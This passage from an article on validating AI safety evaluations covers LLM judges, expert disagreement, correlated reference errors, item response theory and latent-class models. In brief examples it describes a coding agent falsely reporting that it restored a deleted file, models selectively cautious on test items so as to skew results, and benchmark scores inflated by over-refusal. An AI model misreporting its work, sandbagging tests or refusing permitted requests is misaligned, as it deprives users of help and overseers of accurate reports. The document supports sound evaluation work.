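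Forced choices can also lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. One judge labels every clear case correctly and flags all 20 borderline responses, so it disagrees with the first panel 15 times. Another misses 8 of the 40 clearly harmful responses and flags nothing borderline, so it disagrees only 13 times. A developer using the usual agreement rate would pick the second judge, despite its errors on clear cases. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

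Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it treats a single human rating of each item as the truth. They suggest counting an item as harmful if the share of raters who would accept that label exceeds a cut-off. Choosing the cut-off is a policy decision that collecting more labels cannot settle.

Experts disagree most when they have to judge quality or importance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell good AI safety research proposals from poor ones. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal had four raters, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of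 the time. Agreement rose only for preferences held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these made up less than a fifth of the total.

The benchmark therefore keeps only pairs for which a strongly confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on 77% of them. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, the two agreed 83% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time.

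If every pair had a right answer, and the researchers erred independently and equally often, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would then score only about 87%. If the researchers shared mistaken views, they could agree this often while being right less often. The filter also drops every pair that no researcher confidently scored at least two points apart, so close calls have zero probability of inclusion and the benchmark cannot measure how well a model judges them.

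Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work explained 32% of the disagreements. More time might have settled those, and a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the schedule allowed only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. But another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and more reading time would not necessarily resolve those.

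### Failures that experts and judge both miss

In the running example, the judge misses 10 of the 50 harmful responses in the sample. If the experts miss 5 of the same 10, the judge appears to have caught 40 of 45, so its apparent sensitivity is 89% instead of 80%. The estimated failure rate is 4.5%, as before, but the interval is slightly narrower than it would be if the experts' misses were unrelated to the judge's, because the judge and the experts agree more often.

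The effect can be much larger with a weaker reference. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test detects half of the patients with the disease and the new test detects 80%. If the two tests err independently, the new test detects 40 of every 50 patients that the reference detects, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. If their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, the new test detects 48 of the 50 and appears to be 96% sensitive.

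When the expensive measurement misses the same cases as the cheap one, it is often because both use the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth, discusses studies in which experts labelled the same X-rays that the AI system analysed. Their labels are a good reference for whether a shadow is visible on the X-ray, but not for whether the patient has the disease. A three-dimensional scan provides independent evidence, though it detects only 89% to 91% of the cases that tissue samples confirm.

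Safety reviewers who read the same transcript as the judge can make the same mistakes. If a coding agent falsely reports that it restored a deleted file and nothing in the transcript contradicts it, both will probably believe it. Someone would have to inspect the disk to find out whether the file was restored.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Experts can also label every response correctly but measure something other than the harm that concerns the developer. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the models whose clinical answers people preferred more often were not reliably rated better for harmlessness or accuracy. Collecting more votes would narrow the confidence intervals in the preference ranking but would not make preference a better measure of safety.

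The reference measurements in earlier sections have similar limits. A gold reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, exact patching measures the effect of one chosen substitution, and a trial in which novices underuse AI provides little evidence about a determined attacker.

Benchmarks add more steps between the measurement and the harm. In Yu and colleagues' account, a set of prompts stands in for a concept such as safety, and a numerical score stands in for the model's behaviour on those prompts. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 81% tested only for known, predefined risks and 68% used single-turn exchanges. The "true" label was typically the output of an automated classifier or a language-model judge.

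One example is AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. People who checked its automated judge agreed with it closely, with a kappa of 0.86 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). But a language model wrote most of the prompts, and the benchmark does not test longer conversations, so correcting the judge's few errors would not show how often a model causes harm in use.

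Researchers have recently shortened such benchmarks with *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams. The usual model gives each test item a difficulty and a discrimination:

chance of a safe answer = 1/(1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

An AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. If the item's discrimination is 2, a model one unit more able has an 88% chance. Items that nearly every model passes or fails provide little information. An adaptive test therefore uses items whose difficulty is close to each model's estimated ability, favouring those with high discrimination.

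In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) needed only 6 of AIR-Bench 2024's 5,694 items to reproduce the benchmark's ranking of held-out models with a correlation of 0.91. The reference measurement is the full benchmark's own ranking, and Spagliardi and colleagues state that their scores summarise safety-aligned behaviour and do not measure correctness against a ground truth. Random items did about as well as carefully selected ones on one of the six benchmarks, and on another they reached a correlation of 0.9 with fewer items than any other method.

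In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to eight benchmarks and 192 models. They found three underlying abilities, refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and estimated them with three 25-item tests, less than 2% of the full set. A shortened test has the same faults as the full benchmark. AdvBench, one of the eight, detects refusals by matching text strings, so a short version that perfectly predicted its score would reproduce any matching errors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that reproducing a benchmark with fewer items is not evidence that its scores predict how safely a model behaves once deployed, and that future models may need different items.

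The analysis is more useful for finding out what the benchmarks measure. Scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on a test that rewards answering harmless requests, so a model could do well on the first two partly by refusing too much. Do-Not-Answer, which is meant to test refusals, grouped with a test of truthfulness instead of the main refusal tests. This suggests that its name doesn't accurately describe what it measures, though differences in scoring methods may partly explain the grouping.

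The theory can also expose some dishonest test results, because a model is unlikely to fail easy items and pass hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious on only some items, and their check flagged 90% to 97% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the models were extra cautious on every item. Comparing the results with each model's earlier ability estimate caught most of the rest. A model trained to evade such checks would probably be harder to catch.

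### Repeated ratings and planted cases

The simplest remedy for random errors is to have several experts read each response. In the example where experts mislabel 2% of responses, a majority vote of three would reduce the estimate from 6.8% to 5.1%, if their errors were independent. But with a budget of 1,000 readings, the experts could cover only 333 responses, and the standard error of an estimate based on expert labels alone would rise from about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

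Voting doesn't correct errors that the experts share. If all three experts miss the same 10% of harmful responses, the estimate stays at 4.5%. Adjudication, in which a senior expert settles disagreements, doesn't correct them either, because the adjudicator never sees a response that all three passed.

Planted cases can reveal some of these misses. The developer hides responses with deliberate failures, such as a concealed security flaw, among those that the experts read. If the experts catch 90 of 100, the developer can estimate their sensitivity as 90% and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to their count, as with the judge's. Sherwin (2022) derives an equivalent formula for medical reference standards in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. If the experts flag 45 of 1,000 responses as failures, with no false alarms, the corrected count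 is 45/0.9 = 50, which is the true number. Sampling error in the planted cases alone would give a range of about 47 to 55.

The correction assumes that planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. If the experts caught 90% of the planted failures but only 70% of the real ones, they would report 3.5%, and the correction would raise this only to 3.9%. Specificity is even harder to establish. If the experts passed all of 100 planted harmless responses, their false-alarm rate could still be 3%, enough to account for nearly 3 of the 4.5 percentage points they reported.

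### Estimating error rates without a perfect reference

*Latent-class models* treat the true state of each item as unknown and infer it from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect measurements. Hui and Walter introduced the classic version in 1980. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its assumptions. Two tests are used on two populations with different disease rates, each test has the same error rates in both populations, and the tests err independently once the true state is given. The chance that both tests are positive is then

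Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and p is the disease rate in that population. The other three combinations of results have similar formulas. The four frequencies must add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent equations. Two populations supply six, which is enough to solve for two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates. One population would supply only three equations for five unknowns.

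A developer could treat the judge and the experts as the two tests, and two batches of responses with different failure rates as the two populations. If the assumptions held, fitting the statistical model would show that the experts miss 10% of failures, without any better reference. The batches should probably not come from different AI models, because Jiapeng Li found that judges' error rates vary a great deal from one AI model to another.

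The method fails when the experts and the judge miss the same failures. Suppose that 10% of harmful responses contain a subtle flaw that the experts never notice and the judge flags no more often than it flags harmless text, while the experts catch all the other failures. Nothing in the labels separates the subtle failures from harmless responses, so the model counts them as harmless. It fits the data perfectly but estimates a failure rate of 4.5% instead of 5%, and an expert sensitivity of 100% instead of 90%. Adding more judges that miss the same failures would not correct these estimates.

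*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations with 500 patients and five tests. Four were blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients, and the fifth, a bacterial culture, erred independently. When the analysis wrongly assumed that all five erred independently, its 95% intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of runs. Allowing for shared errors among infected patients raised this to 97%.

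The analyst has to know which measurements share errors, and the data may not show this. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, report that different forms of dependence between tests are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. They also found that the models fitted poorly when the disease was rare, and the failures that safety tests look for are usually rare too. Their remedy is to obtain a better reference for some of the items. For a coding agent, this could mean running the code and inspecting the files for a random subset of tasks instead of reading the transcripts.

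### Whether an imperfect reference still helps

A correction that wrongly assumes independent errors can still be better than no correction. In Keddie and colleagues' simulations, treating the culture as perfect was worse than assuming that its errors were independent of the blood tests' errors. Treating it as perfect underestimated the blood tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the intervals for specificity never contained the true value. The independence assumption is also sometimes reasonable. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between different laboratory methods.

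An imperfect reference can distort comparisons less than absolute figures. If two AI models fail 5% and 10% of the time and experts catch 90% of each model's failures, they report 4.5% and 9%, so the second model's reported failure rate is still twice the first's. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that an imperfect reference usually caused only limited bias in the difference between two tests. Strong bias appeared only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. AI developers have reason to worry about a related exception, in which experts miss more of one model's failures because they are subtler. If the experts caught only 45% of the second model's failures, both models would appear to fail 4.5% of the time.

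Relying on an imperfect reference is hardest to justify when a developer has to show that a failure rate is below a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a certification test should pass a model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% only 5% of the time. If the experts miss a tenth of the failures, a test using the tuned estimator would pass that model about 24% of the time with 1,000 labels and about 90% of the time with 10,000. Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security, and a larger validation sample can add to it. They recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do.

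A developer can also calculate how wrong the experts would have to be to change the decision. If the experts report a 4.5% failure rate and the limit is 6%, the model is acceptable as long as they catch at least 75% of failures, ignoring sampling error. Planted cases and independent checks can then test whether they do. If the experts find no failures in 1,000 responses, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% if they would have noticed every failure, and 0.6% if they would have noticed only half.
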